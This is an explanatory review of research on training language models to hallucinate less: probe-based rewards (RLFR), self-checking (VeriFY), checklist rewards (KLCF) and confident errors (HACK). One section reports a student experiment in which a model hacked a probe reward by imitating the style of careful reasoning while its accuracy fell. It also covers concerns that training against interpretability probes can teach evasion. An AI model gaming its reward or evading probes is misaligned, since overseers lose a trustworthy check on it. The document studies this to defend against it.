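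The next 35 points come from placing each correction or retraction in the running text and letting the model continue from there. This may help because a corrected error no longer leads to others, or because having corrections in its context makes the model more cautious in the rest of the text.

The results for the original Gemma favour the second explanation. With the same probes and its own corrections in the text, its false claims fell from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer, even though it dealt properly with only about 21% of the errors the probes caught. Removing so few errors could hardly have prevented so many later ones, particularly as Zhao and colleagues found that planted errors barely affected the rest of a biography. Inserting corrections at random points would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

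The last 13 points are the net effect of the model's corrections. On average, the model fixes or retracts 3.1 false claims per answer, and these no longer count as errors. It also changes or withdraws 0.9 true claims that the probe wrongly flagged, and each of these counts as a new error. This leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4 errors per answer, 58% below 17.5. A reader still sees all 9.6 false claims, some followed by a correction.

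For the untrained Gemma with probes and corrections in its text, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 31%. Training therefore accounts for roughly 27 of the 58 points. Fine-tuning on the examples used to train the two reward probes, without reinforcement learning, gave a 39.4% reduction in a single run but did not reduce the errors in the model's original text.

The 58% figure also depends on writing 32 responses to each flagged claim, finding the most common choice of action among them, and using a probe to pick the best response that takes that action. This step adds little after training, because a single response already gives a reduction of about 57%. It helps the untrained model more. Using the probes to choose among 256 responses raised untrained Gemma's success rate on caught errors from 17% to 34%. Using Gemma's own written grades, from one to ten, to choose among the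 same responses raised the rate to only 22%. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of the responses that was missing from its written grades.

### Missed errors and withdrawn facts

The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked out. In actual use it relies on the first probe to find the claims, and its performance is more modest. Its precision is 0.85 and its recall is 0.56, so 85% of the claims it flags are false, but it misses 44% of the false claims. These may include confident errors, whose activations can resemble those of correctly remembered facts.

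The model then fixes 22% of the errors caught, correctly retracts 36% and mishandles the other 42%, for example by replacing one wrong date with another. So out of every 100 false claims in the text, the system fixes about 12, retracts 20, mishandles 24 and misses 44.

The trained model keeps almost none of the true claims that the probe flags by mistake, whereas the original model kept between 29% and 44% of them when it wrote corrections into its text. This happens because the reward gives nothing for defending a claim. The probe seldom flags true claims, so the damage is limited to about one per answer, but with a less precise probe the same behavior would be a serious problem.

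In about 3% of answers, a mistaken intervention disrupts the whole answer. One prompt was about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The model discussed the case, wrote that it knew of no case by that name, and then kept describing the case and retracting what it had written. Prasad and colleagues expect that training the model with corrections already in its text would solve this problem, but they have not tested it.

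The trained model makes 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so the improvement does not come from saying less. When corrections appear in the text, the trained model makes 59.1. The number of claims not judged false rises from about 46 to 50, though the grader could not verify some of these. When Gemini compared the two models' answers without corrections, it chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

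Other abilities stayed nearly the same. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 72.3% to 73.0%. Scores on the other eight benchmarks changed by no more than one point.

### What the cheap reward leaves out

RLFR's main practical advantage is that its rewards are cheaper than web-based checking. Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, or about $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Having Gemini check each of the 32,768 responses per update with a web search, at $35 per thousand requests, would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. In their announcement, Prasad and colleagues give a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for the full training run, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

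This comparison omits the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked about five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded some 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price per request, this labeling would cost around $58,000. Including it would make RLFR five to six times cheaper than a searching judge for a single training run, rather than 90 times. The advantage grows if developers reuse the probes for further runs.

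RLFR also depends on outside facts. Its probes read internal signals, but they were trained on labels from a model with a search engine. In this respect RLFR is closer to FactTune-FS, which scores claims against Wikipedia, than to FactTune-MC, which uses no reference text. A developer who wanted probes for a specialised field, such as a company's internal records, would first need a person or system that could check claims in that field.

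Another problem is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompts and search tools, supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes can learn to accept it too, and the evaluation will not count it as an error. The researchers reduced random mistakes in the training labels by keeping a verdict only when two separate checks agreed. They also checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

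An audit by Obeso and colleagues found that their labelling procedure, which used a different model, wrongly flagged 16% of correct entities. At that rate, a grader would mark about eight of 50 true claims as false, roughly as many as the errors RLFR leaves in an answer. Human ratings of answers written before and after training would show how much of the 58% reduction is real, as they did for FactTune-FS.

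### Could a model satisfy the probe without becoming accurate?

Reinforcement learning favors whatever earns a high score, so a probe that predicts accuracy well on ordinary text can become misleading once a model is trained to score well on it. Because the probe reads activations from a frozen copy, the model can't raise its score by changing its own activations, but it can still learn wording that the probe scores too highly.

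In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), two students in a reinforcement learning course at Stanford, showed on a small scale how badly this can fail. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model about 24 times smaller than Gemma-3-12B. Its task was Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer, so throughout training the students could compare the probe's scores with whether the answers were correct.

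Their probe read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe only to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when it was the only reward, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 updates while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. The two measures stayed fairly close for about the first 30 updates.

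The model had learned the style of a correct answer. In a second run, started from an earlier version of the model, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven typical features of careful reasoning, such as numbered steps and words like "verified". In a model rewarded for correct answers instead, 15% of responses contained at least three of these features. After training on the probe's score, all responses contained at least three, but only 8% were correct. Asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model wrote that it would go step by step, then gave a calculation that used 97 twice and did not equal 62.

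The experiment differs from RLFR in ways that probably made collapse more likely. The students replaced its supposedly frozen copy with the latest version of the model in each round. Its probe read a single token and supplied the whole reward. RLFR's reward probes read the whole response, and separate checks limit what the model can gain from unreadable or vague text. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes like these, which use attention to weigh different tokens, also remain more reliable when a model's responses grow longer during training.

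But the students' model exploited the probe mainly through its wording, and a truly frozen copy would not necessarily have stopped that. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the answer-checking program did prevent the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. RLFR also multiplies its probe scores by other judgements, but these concern readability and relevance, so the probe is the only check on whether a correction is true.

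Prasad and colleagues reply that, in their setting, learning to correct errors was easier for the model than evading the probe. Their results support this for the amount of training they did. Gemini, which did not supply the training reward, judged far more of the corrections successful at the end of training than at the start. The reward probes also had a success rate of about 55% at choosing good responses, whether they used the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's.

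The second probe, which finds false claims, also kept working. It caught about 62% of them before training and 61% after, when the corrections stayed outside the text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward did not penalise the model for having its claims flagged. Training therefore put little pressure on the model to hide false claims from the probe.

An easy honest solution may protect RLFR. A model that is unsure of a date can earn a good reward by admitting it, whereas the small Qwen model could not solve many of its puzzles and had no option to abstain. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* gives a similar explanation. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that results on lying also depend on the set-up, since training with a probe that detects lies can make a model either more honest or better at evading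 the probe.

The quality of the signal also matters. An earlier version of RLFR used Gemma's written grades as the reward, and the model began to hallucinate more. Rewards based on a majority vote among samples can also collapse, even though they involve no probe.

Some AI safety researchers object to the whole approach because they think optimising a model against a tool for reading its internals eventually makes the tool unreliable, leaving developers with one less way to check the model. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* summarises this view. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* answers that such training could help safety and that only research can settle whether it does. A common proposal is to keep some measures out of training so that developers can use them to detect when the reward has stopped tracking the truth.

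Such a measure exists for hallucinations because people can look up the facts. Probe rewards are therefore safer to use against factual errors than against deception, since nobody can look up what a model intends. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training could still teach a model to evade their probes. They stopped training after 360 updates, while the share of errors the model fixed was still rising.

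## Training a model to leave out what it does not know: VeriFY, KLCF and calibration-aware generation

With RLFR, readers see a false claim before its correction or retraction, but a model can also deal with a doubtful claim before it reaches the reader. Suppose a model is writing a biography of the aviator Amelia Earhart and a signal marks her exact date of birth as doubtful. The model can state the date anyway, hedge, leave the date out, or decline to write the biography. It can hedge by adding "probably" or by giving a less specific fact, such as the year alone.

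Declining to answer makes sense for a short question, but declining to write a whole biography because one date is uncertain also withholds the facts the model does know. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) removes individual claims below a confidence threshold, though a high threshold can leave an empty answer. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, replace each doubtful claim with the most specific version that passes the threshold, and delete it only if none does. They give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which in 2023 wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Without the word "first", the claim would have been true. Across five models and two sets of long answers, replacing claims this way gave a better balance between errors and retained information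 than deleting them.

### What a higher threshold costs

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, arrive at the earlier rule for answering under a penalty, but apply it to each claim separately. If a correct claim is worth $u_1$ to the reader and a false one costs $u_2$, the model should include a claim when its probability $p$ of being correct satisfies

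$$p \ge \frac{u_2}{u_1+u_2}$$

Here is an invented biography with 25 claims, 17 of them correct. In the last three columns, each correct claim earns one point and each wrong claim loses one, three or five.

| Confidence threshold | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Precision | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 | 68% | 9 | −7 | −23 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 12 | 4 | −4 |
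| 0.7 | 13 | 2 | 87% | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Raising the threshold removes both wrong and correct claims, but later steps remove more correct claims for each wrong one. The first step removes four wrong claims and one correct one, while the last removes one wrong claim and four correct ones. Precision improves at every step, so it can't be used to choose where to stop. The model is confident in the wrong claim that remains at 0.9, so only a threshold above that confidence would remove it.

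### How VeriFY trains a model to check its answer

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, apply this idea to short questions. Their method, VeriFY, fine-tunes a model on written-out checks of its own answers. They build each training example as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model writes a related question that tests this answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
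3. The first model answers the new question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It then answers the original question again, with the new question and answer in its prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an admission that the model does not know.

After training, the model writes the whole check itself before giving its final answer, so it needs neither the larger model nor repeated sampling.

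In one example, the question is who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared in 1950. The model first answers Dwight Eisenhower, then answers Harry Truman both when the question is reworded and when it returns to the original question. Because the answers conflict, the example ends with the model declining to answer. But Truman is correct, so this example trains the model to withhold a correct answer it has just found.

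Training on such examples could also teach the model its own false answers. Altinisik and colleagues therefore identify the false answers and leave them out of the training loss, but keep them in the text so that the model can learn to react to them. They keep an example only if the first answer was right and the check agreed, or if the first answer was wrong and the check disagreed. This filter discards every case where the model repeated its mistake, so the model never practises declining to answer in those cases.

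### Fewer mistakes for fewer lost answers

The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions the model answered correctly and wrongly. It declined the rest. Knowledge probing fine-tunes a model to say it does not know whenever its original answer was wrong. Self-consistency filtering samples more answers and keeps the original only if at least half of them support it. The VeriFY figures are for the version that excludes everything up to the last false answer from the loss.

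| Model | Original | Knowledge probing | Self-consistency | VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 / 40.8 | 46.6 / 13.2 | 50.0 / 16.4 | 55.5 / 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 / 40.5 | 33.5 / 5.7 | 14.8 / 1.7 | 52.2 / 19.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 64.3 / 6.9 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 52.9 / 7.9 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |
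| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 / 23.1 | 62.4 / 6.4 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 70.9 / 7.2 |

Knowledge probing lowered these models' share of correct answers by 10 to 22 points, while VeriFY lowered it by only two to six. The comparison is clearest on Llama-3.1-8B, where the two methods left almost the same share of wrong answers but VeriFY's share of correct answers was 5.6 points higher.

VeriFY's advantage over self-consistency is less certain. On Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY gave only 0.7 points more correct answers and 1.3 points fewer wrong ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistency left far fewer mistakes but also lost many more correct answers, so it is the better choice if avoiding a mistake matters more than about 2.3 times as much as keeping a correct answer. Self-consistency's very low score on Qwen2.5-3B probably comes from the set-up, because the small model had to judge whether its own answers agreed. Altinisik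 and colleagues suggest that self-consistency may need a more capable judge, and they used one to build VeriFY's training data.

VeriFY also helped on questions from other datasets. On HotpotQA, Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers fell from 46.7% to 25.9% and its correct answers from 37.0% to 30.8%, so almost half of the answers it still gave were wrong. Training data from a different model family worked much less well. Qwen2.5-7B declined only 0.3% of TriviaQA questions after training on Gemma-2-9B's checks, which suggests that a model has to learn from its own uncertainty.

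### Comparing models that answer different numbers of questions

A model that declines more questions will usually make fewer mistakes, even if it chooses them badly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate. It gives the hypothetical example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and the second 8%, but the second might match the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair test therefore compares error rates when both models answer the same share of questions.

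Zhang and colleagues ran this test on TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a mistake. They compared it with the untrained model plus a semantic entropy threshold, set so that both answered equally often. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the untrained model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and on 84.6% of those declined under the threshold. TruthRL's answers were still more accurate because training had improved the answers themselves, not the choice of when to decline.

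The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and used a separate probe to decide when to abstain. At equal answer rates, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though TruthRL did better in ten of the 27 comparisons. Developers can also change the abstention threshold without retraining.

VeriFY and self-consistency can be roughly compared only on Gemma-2-9B, where both answered about 85% of the questions. Of the answers given, 11.8% were wrong with VeriFY and 13.2% with self-consistency. For the other models in the table, the answer rates differ too much to tell how well each method selects answers to withhold.

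### KLCF: rewarding facts the model can already express

Training a model to write long answers should discourage false claims without discouraging detail. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes KLCF, a reward built for this purpose from facts the base model can already express. For each training question, the base model writes eight answers. Other models extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, excluding duplicates and trivial ones, become a checklist of about 11 facts per question.

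During training, a checker compares each new answer with this list. If the answer states $N_s$ of the facts correctly, contradicts $N_c$ and omits $N_o$, the first two rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_s}{N_s+N_c+N_o}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_s}{N_s+N_c}$$

The checklist cannot judge claims about anything else, so a truthfulness model scores every claim in the answer. This is a copy of the base model, fine-tuned on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. If it gives claim $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being true, an answer with $n$ claims earns

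$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

In the main version, the total reward is

$$R = \tfrac14 R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac14 R_{\text{precision}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{truth}} + R_{\text{other}}$$

where the last term covers general quality, length and format. Suppose an answer states six of ten checklist facts, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims have an average truth score of 0.8. The three rewards are 0.60, 0.86 and 0.80, and together they contribute 0.76.

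Li and colleagues varied the weights when training Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and its recall uses a target of 32 correct facts. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's LongFact answers to the base model's, judging both accuracy and completeness.

| Weights (recall, precision, truth) | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Win rate |
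|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 49.0% | 69.5% | 96.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 67.9% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

Trained with only the truth reward, the model got the best FActScore by leaving out much of what it knew, and GPT-4.1 usually preferred the untrained model's answers. Trained with only the checklist rewards, it covered more facts but was hardly more accurate. The main version raised LongWiki precision by about 12 points without losing recall. Using FActScore itself as the reward raised LongWiki precision by only four points and cut recall to 53.2%.

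These gains look large partly because the starting point is a base model without instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B already has a FActScore of 61.1%, about the same as the base model after KLCF. KLCF raised the instruction-tuned version's FActScore to 65.0%, mainly by adding correct detail. Its LongFact recall, with a target of 64 facts, rose from 41.2% to 68.6%, while precision rose from 78.8% to 80.8%.

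KLCF needs no searches during reinforcement learning, so computing rewards takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. But it still depends on Wikipedia to build the checklist and train the truthfulness model, which takes about 20 hours beforehand. The 14-billion-parameter truthfulness model judged 83% of claims correctly on a balanced test, so it rewards some false claims and discourages some true ones.

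### Calibration-aware generation: explore first, then select

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, so they can consider doubtful facts without including them in the answer. Luo and colleagues' calibration-aware generation trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable steps.

To make the training data, the model writes its reasoning and an answer for each of about 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum. VeriScore uses a search engine to check the claims in each reasoning step, and the step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and softening or removing the rest. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the reliability labels and the rewritten answer in one pass, with no search needed after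 training.

Luo and colleagues compared this with two reinforcement learning rewards that use retrieval. One combines VeriScore precision with detail and relevance, like the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed. The other is the all-or-nothing reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The table shows average precision, recall and F1 over five sets of long-answer questions, including biographies.

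| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 / 79.4 / 65.6 | 62.7 / 79.9 / 67.5 | 62.9 / 67.7 / 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 / 78.0 / 65.2 | 64.9 / 81.1 / 69.2 | 63.0 / 80.6 / 68.0 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 62.7 / 76.2 / 65.8 | 63.8 / 80.7 / 68.5 | 62.6 / 81.0 / 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware | 70.8 / 73.1 / 69.1 | 72.5 / 78.8 / 73.1 | 70.4 / 79.0 / 71.8 |

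Calibration-aware training gave 7 to 11 points more precision than the two rewards and 2 to 5 points less recall. On biographies, it raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 30.7% to 45.6% and lowered recall from 65.2% to 57.9%. A version trained to decline whole questions did much worse, with an average F1 of 30.2 for Qwen3-8B, because declining a question loses every fact that a long answer would have contained.

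The reliability labels contribute to these gains. Without them, training on the rewritten answers raised Qwen3-14B's biography F1 from 43.5 to 48.1, compared with 54.7 for the full method. Changing unreliable labels to reliable ones also made the model's answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter.

Recall may understate how much correct information the answers lose. The final answers of the three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter, yet recall fell only slightly for the two in the table. Some of the missing text may have been filler. But VeriScore's recall does not count correct facts beyond a target number, so a long answer can lose many of them without any change in recall. Counting the correct claims per answer would show how much useful detail was lost.

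The scoring rule also affects the choice of threshold. Luo and colleagues got the best F1 when they counted a step as reliable if at least 40% to 50% of its claims had support. Their formula justifies a 40% threshold only if a mistake does two thirds as much harm as a correct fact does good. That weighting may suit a casual question but not one about medication.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, it used the same tools for training and evaluation. VeriScore supplied the reliability labels and measured the results, and GPT-5 rewrote the training answers and ran the final evaluation. Second, the VeriScore reward left Llama-3.1-8B's precision unchanged, whereas similar rewards raised it by more than 20 points in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Different starting models and test questions may explain some of this gap, but the baseline may also have been poorly tuned.

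### Letting the user choose the level

VeriFY, KLCF and calibration-aware generation each set a single balance between accuracy and detail during training, although users' needs differ. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" lets developers directly control this balance. Zhang and colleagues, however, retrained TruthRL with different rewards and found that its answer rate barely changed. Even when changing the reward works, each new balance requires another training run.

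*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user ask for a factuality level in the prompt, such as 80%. The training data starts with biographies written by Mistral-7B. GPT-4 splits each one into claims, and Mistral estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The researchers delete the least likely claims until the rest reach the target FActScore, and GPT-4 joins what remains into a text. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people.

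The table shows how many biographies of 183 other people met the requested level.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Level in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Level in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped where prompting alone did not, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed the requested level of accuracy. The trained model met the 90% target only 12.6% of the time when asked for 90%, but at least 23.6% of the time when asked for 100%, since a fully correct biography also meets the 90% target. A user who wants 90% accuracy is therefore more likely to get it by asking for 100%, probably because the model then writes fewer claims.

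Gong and colleagues measure a biography's informativeness by counting all its claims, including the wrong ones. This makes inaccurate biographies look more informative than they are, though the problem matters less when comparing biographies that are equally accurate. At similar accuracy, the trained model's biographies contained slightly more claims than the untrained model's.

### When leaving something out helps the reader

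Leaving out claims is worthwhile when the mistakes this prevents matter more than the correct facts it removes. Knowledge probing removed 5.3 points of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but also 9.7 points of correct ones, so it helps only if a wrong answer does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. FactTune's reference-free version had a better ratio on Llama 1 biographies, removing about three wrong claims for every correct one. Reporting only precision or the hallucination rate hides this difference and makes any method that leaves more out look better than it is.

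The harm from omitting a fact also depends on what the fact is used for. Leaving a doubtful birthday out of a biography does little harm, and someone who needs it can look it up. But if a model is unsure about a drug interaction and leaves it out, a patient may conclude that the drugs are safe to combine. In that case the model should state its uncertainty, even though the warning adds no supported claim and may not raise its FActScore.

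If a model writing a biography knows that a politician was convicted of fraud but is unsure of the year, deleting the whole sentence would also give a false impression of the politician's life. Goren and colleagues' approach would drop only the year.

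## Confident errors that the signals miss: the HACK experiments

A model can leave out a doubtful claim only if some signal marks the claim as doubtful. Confident errors lack that mark, because the false answer has a high probability or recurs in nearly every sample. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked at how certain a model was when it made an error and also at whether it could have answered correctly. (The name stands for "hallucinations along certainty and knowledge axes".) This gives four types of hallucination:

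| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Hesitation suggests that the model failed to retrieve a fact it had learned. In an uninformed guess, the model may repeat a falsehood from its training text or make up a plausible answer. Certainty misalignment is harder to explain, because the model confidently gives a false answer to a question that it answers correctly under another prompt. The distinction affects which remedies can work, since a different prompt can bring out a fact only if the model has learned it.

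*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, described certainty misalignment under the name CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". It used two prompts to induce errors on questions the models could answer, and found that the models were highly certain in 10% to 40% of these errors. It excluded cases where a model is certain of a false answer because it never learned the true one. HACK added more prompts, a test of whether its knowledge labels are valid, and a score for comparing remedies.

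### Inducing errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B short-answer questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. The prompt contained three example questions with answers. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six of its answers exactly matched the listed one, and as not knowing it if none did. They excluded the 3% to 5% of questions where only some answers matched.

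The models met this standard on about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and one third of those in Natural Questions. The standard requires only that a model answer reliably under one prompt. A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in six attempts, so the questions counted as unknown probably include some whose answers the model had stored.

The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some told the model to be accurate, and others imitated a character, such as a nervous grandmother. One, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. Another group was meant to resemble ordinary use, with openings such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?"

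When asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama-3.1 originally answered correctly with "polar bear". When the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Under a similar instruction, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean, which is correct, to the Pacific.

Such errors occurred on 3.7% to 6.4% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7.1% to 13.9% of the known Natural Questions, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Prompts that asked for accuracy caused about as many errors as the others. The wording may not be the only cause, though, because the new prompts also contained one example question instead of three. In a separate check, removing all the examples changed about a fifth of the knowledge labels, far more than swapping one set of examples for another. Repeating the original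 prompt with a single example would show how many errors come from using fewer examples alone.

### How many of these errors are certain

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways. They used the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers:

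$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left( N_{\text{errors above } t} + N_{\text{correct below } t} \right)$$

Here each $N$ is a number of answers. The researchers used equal numbers of errors and correct answers. With the natural proportions, correct answers would greatly outnumber errors, so the threshold would fall to include more of them, and more errors would also count as certain. The researchers also discarded apparent errors that might be correct answers worded differently, which removed between 10% and 45% of the cases.

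Even with these precautions, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were highly certain, depending on the measure and the questions. For Mistral, 17.6% of the TriviaQA errors and 39.6% of the Natural Questions errors were above the threshold by token probability, compared with 11.2% and 20.0% by semantic entropy. Multiplying the token probability figures by Mistral's error rates on ordinary-sounding prompts suggests that, of the questions it knew, it was confidently wrong on about 1% in TriviaQA and 4% in Natural Questions.

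Instruction tuning increased the certainty of errors. In one comparison, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. The larger Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, made errors with at least as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version.

Confident errors recurred on the same questions across prompts more often than chance would predict. For each pair of prompts, the researchers divided the number of questions that produced a confident error under both by the number that did so under at least one. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the average overlap ranged from 26% to 41% across six models, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Most of the confident errors in a pair still appeared under only one of the two prompts.

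### Testing the knowledge labels with steering

To check whether the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used ITI-style steering, which adds a fixed direction to some of a model's activations. Steering brings in no outside facts, so it should repair errors mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it repaired 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of the errors on the others. The corresponding ranges on Natural Questions were 7% to 23% and 2% to 7%.

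This difference supports the labels, but it does not show that steering acted specifically on stored knowledge. The correct answer to a known question may be a close second choice, and almost any disturbance might make the model give it. Steering in a random direction, as Li and colleagues did for ITI, would be a useful control.

Steering is also a poor remedy, because it spoils some correct answers. Suppose Llama-3.1 is asked 1,000 Natural Questions items that it knows the answers to, using ordinary-sounding prompts. At the rates in HACK, it would answer about 106 wrongly, and steering would repair 20 of those but turn about 60 correct answers into errors. Steering works better for Mistral with prompts that ask for accuracy, where it would repair about 22 errors and cause 13. Without a way to tell which answers need repair, even a low rate of spoiled correct answers can outweigh the benefit.

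### The CM-Score

A method for reducing hallucinations can do well on average while missing most confident errors. Simhi and colleagues therefore proposed the CM-Score, where CM stands for certainty misalignment. If $C$ is the set of highly certain errors on known questions and $M$ is the set of errors that a method prevents, then

$$\text{CM-Score} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|}$$

A method that withholds 50 of 200 such errors scores 0.25. The strict version counts an error only if all three measures rate it as certain, while the flexible version requires at least one.

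Prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, scored lowest. Methods that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain came next, followed by an ordinary probe on the model's activations. A probe whose training data contained a high proportion of confident errors scored highest, beating the existing methods by 1% to 5%. The ordinary probe did almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general, whereas the prompting and certainty-based methods did much worse on confident errors.

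Certainty-based methods rank low partly because of how the errors were selected. The CM-Score covers only errors that certainty measures have already rated as certain, so a method that relies on certainty is bound to miss most of them. The result for probes is more informative because activations were not used to choose the errors. The score also ignores correct answers that a method withholds, so a model that declined every question would score 1. Simhi and colleagues therefore also report accuracy.

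HACK covers only short answers from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, all released in 2024. The researchers also induced the errors deliberately, so mistakes in everyday use may have other causes. In a biography, for instance, the text before a claim acts as part of its prompt and could trigger errors that HACK's introductions do not. Exact matching is a smaller concern, since only one of 40 apparent errors that the researchers checked by hand was a correct answer.

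### When every sample repeats the same falsehood

Errors on questions whose answers the model knows are a small share of all errors. For 64 of every 100 questions in Natural Questions, Mistral never gave a correct answer. It knew the answers to 31, and the ordinary-sounding prompts caused errors on about three of those. HACK does not report how many of the errors on the 64 were confident.

*Too Consistent to Detect* studies self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in all 15 sampled answers. None of these samples is correct, so HACK's six-answer test would normally classify the model as lacking the answer. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors on which their samples disagreed, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The share of errors that repeated sampling can reveal therefore shrinks as models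 improve.

The paper then tested several detectors on two sets of answers. Both sets included correct answers, but one contained only self-consistent errors and the other only errors where the samples disagreed. The table averages AUROC over four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which contains science questions.

| Detector | Samples disagree | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
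| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
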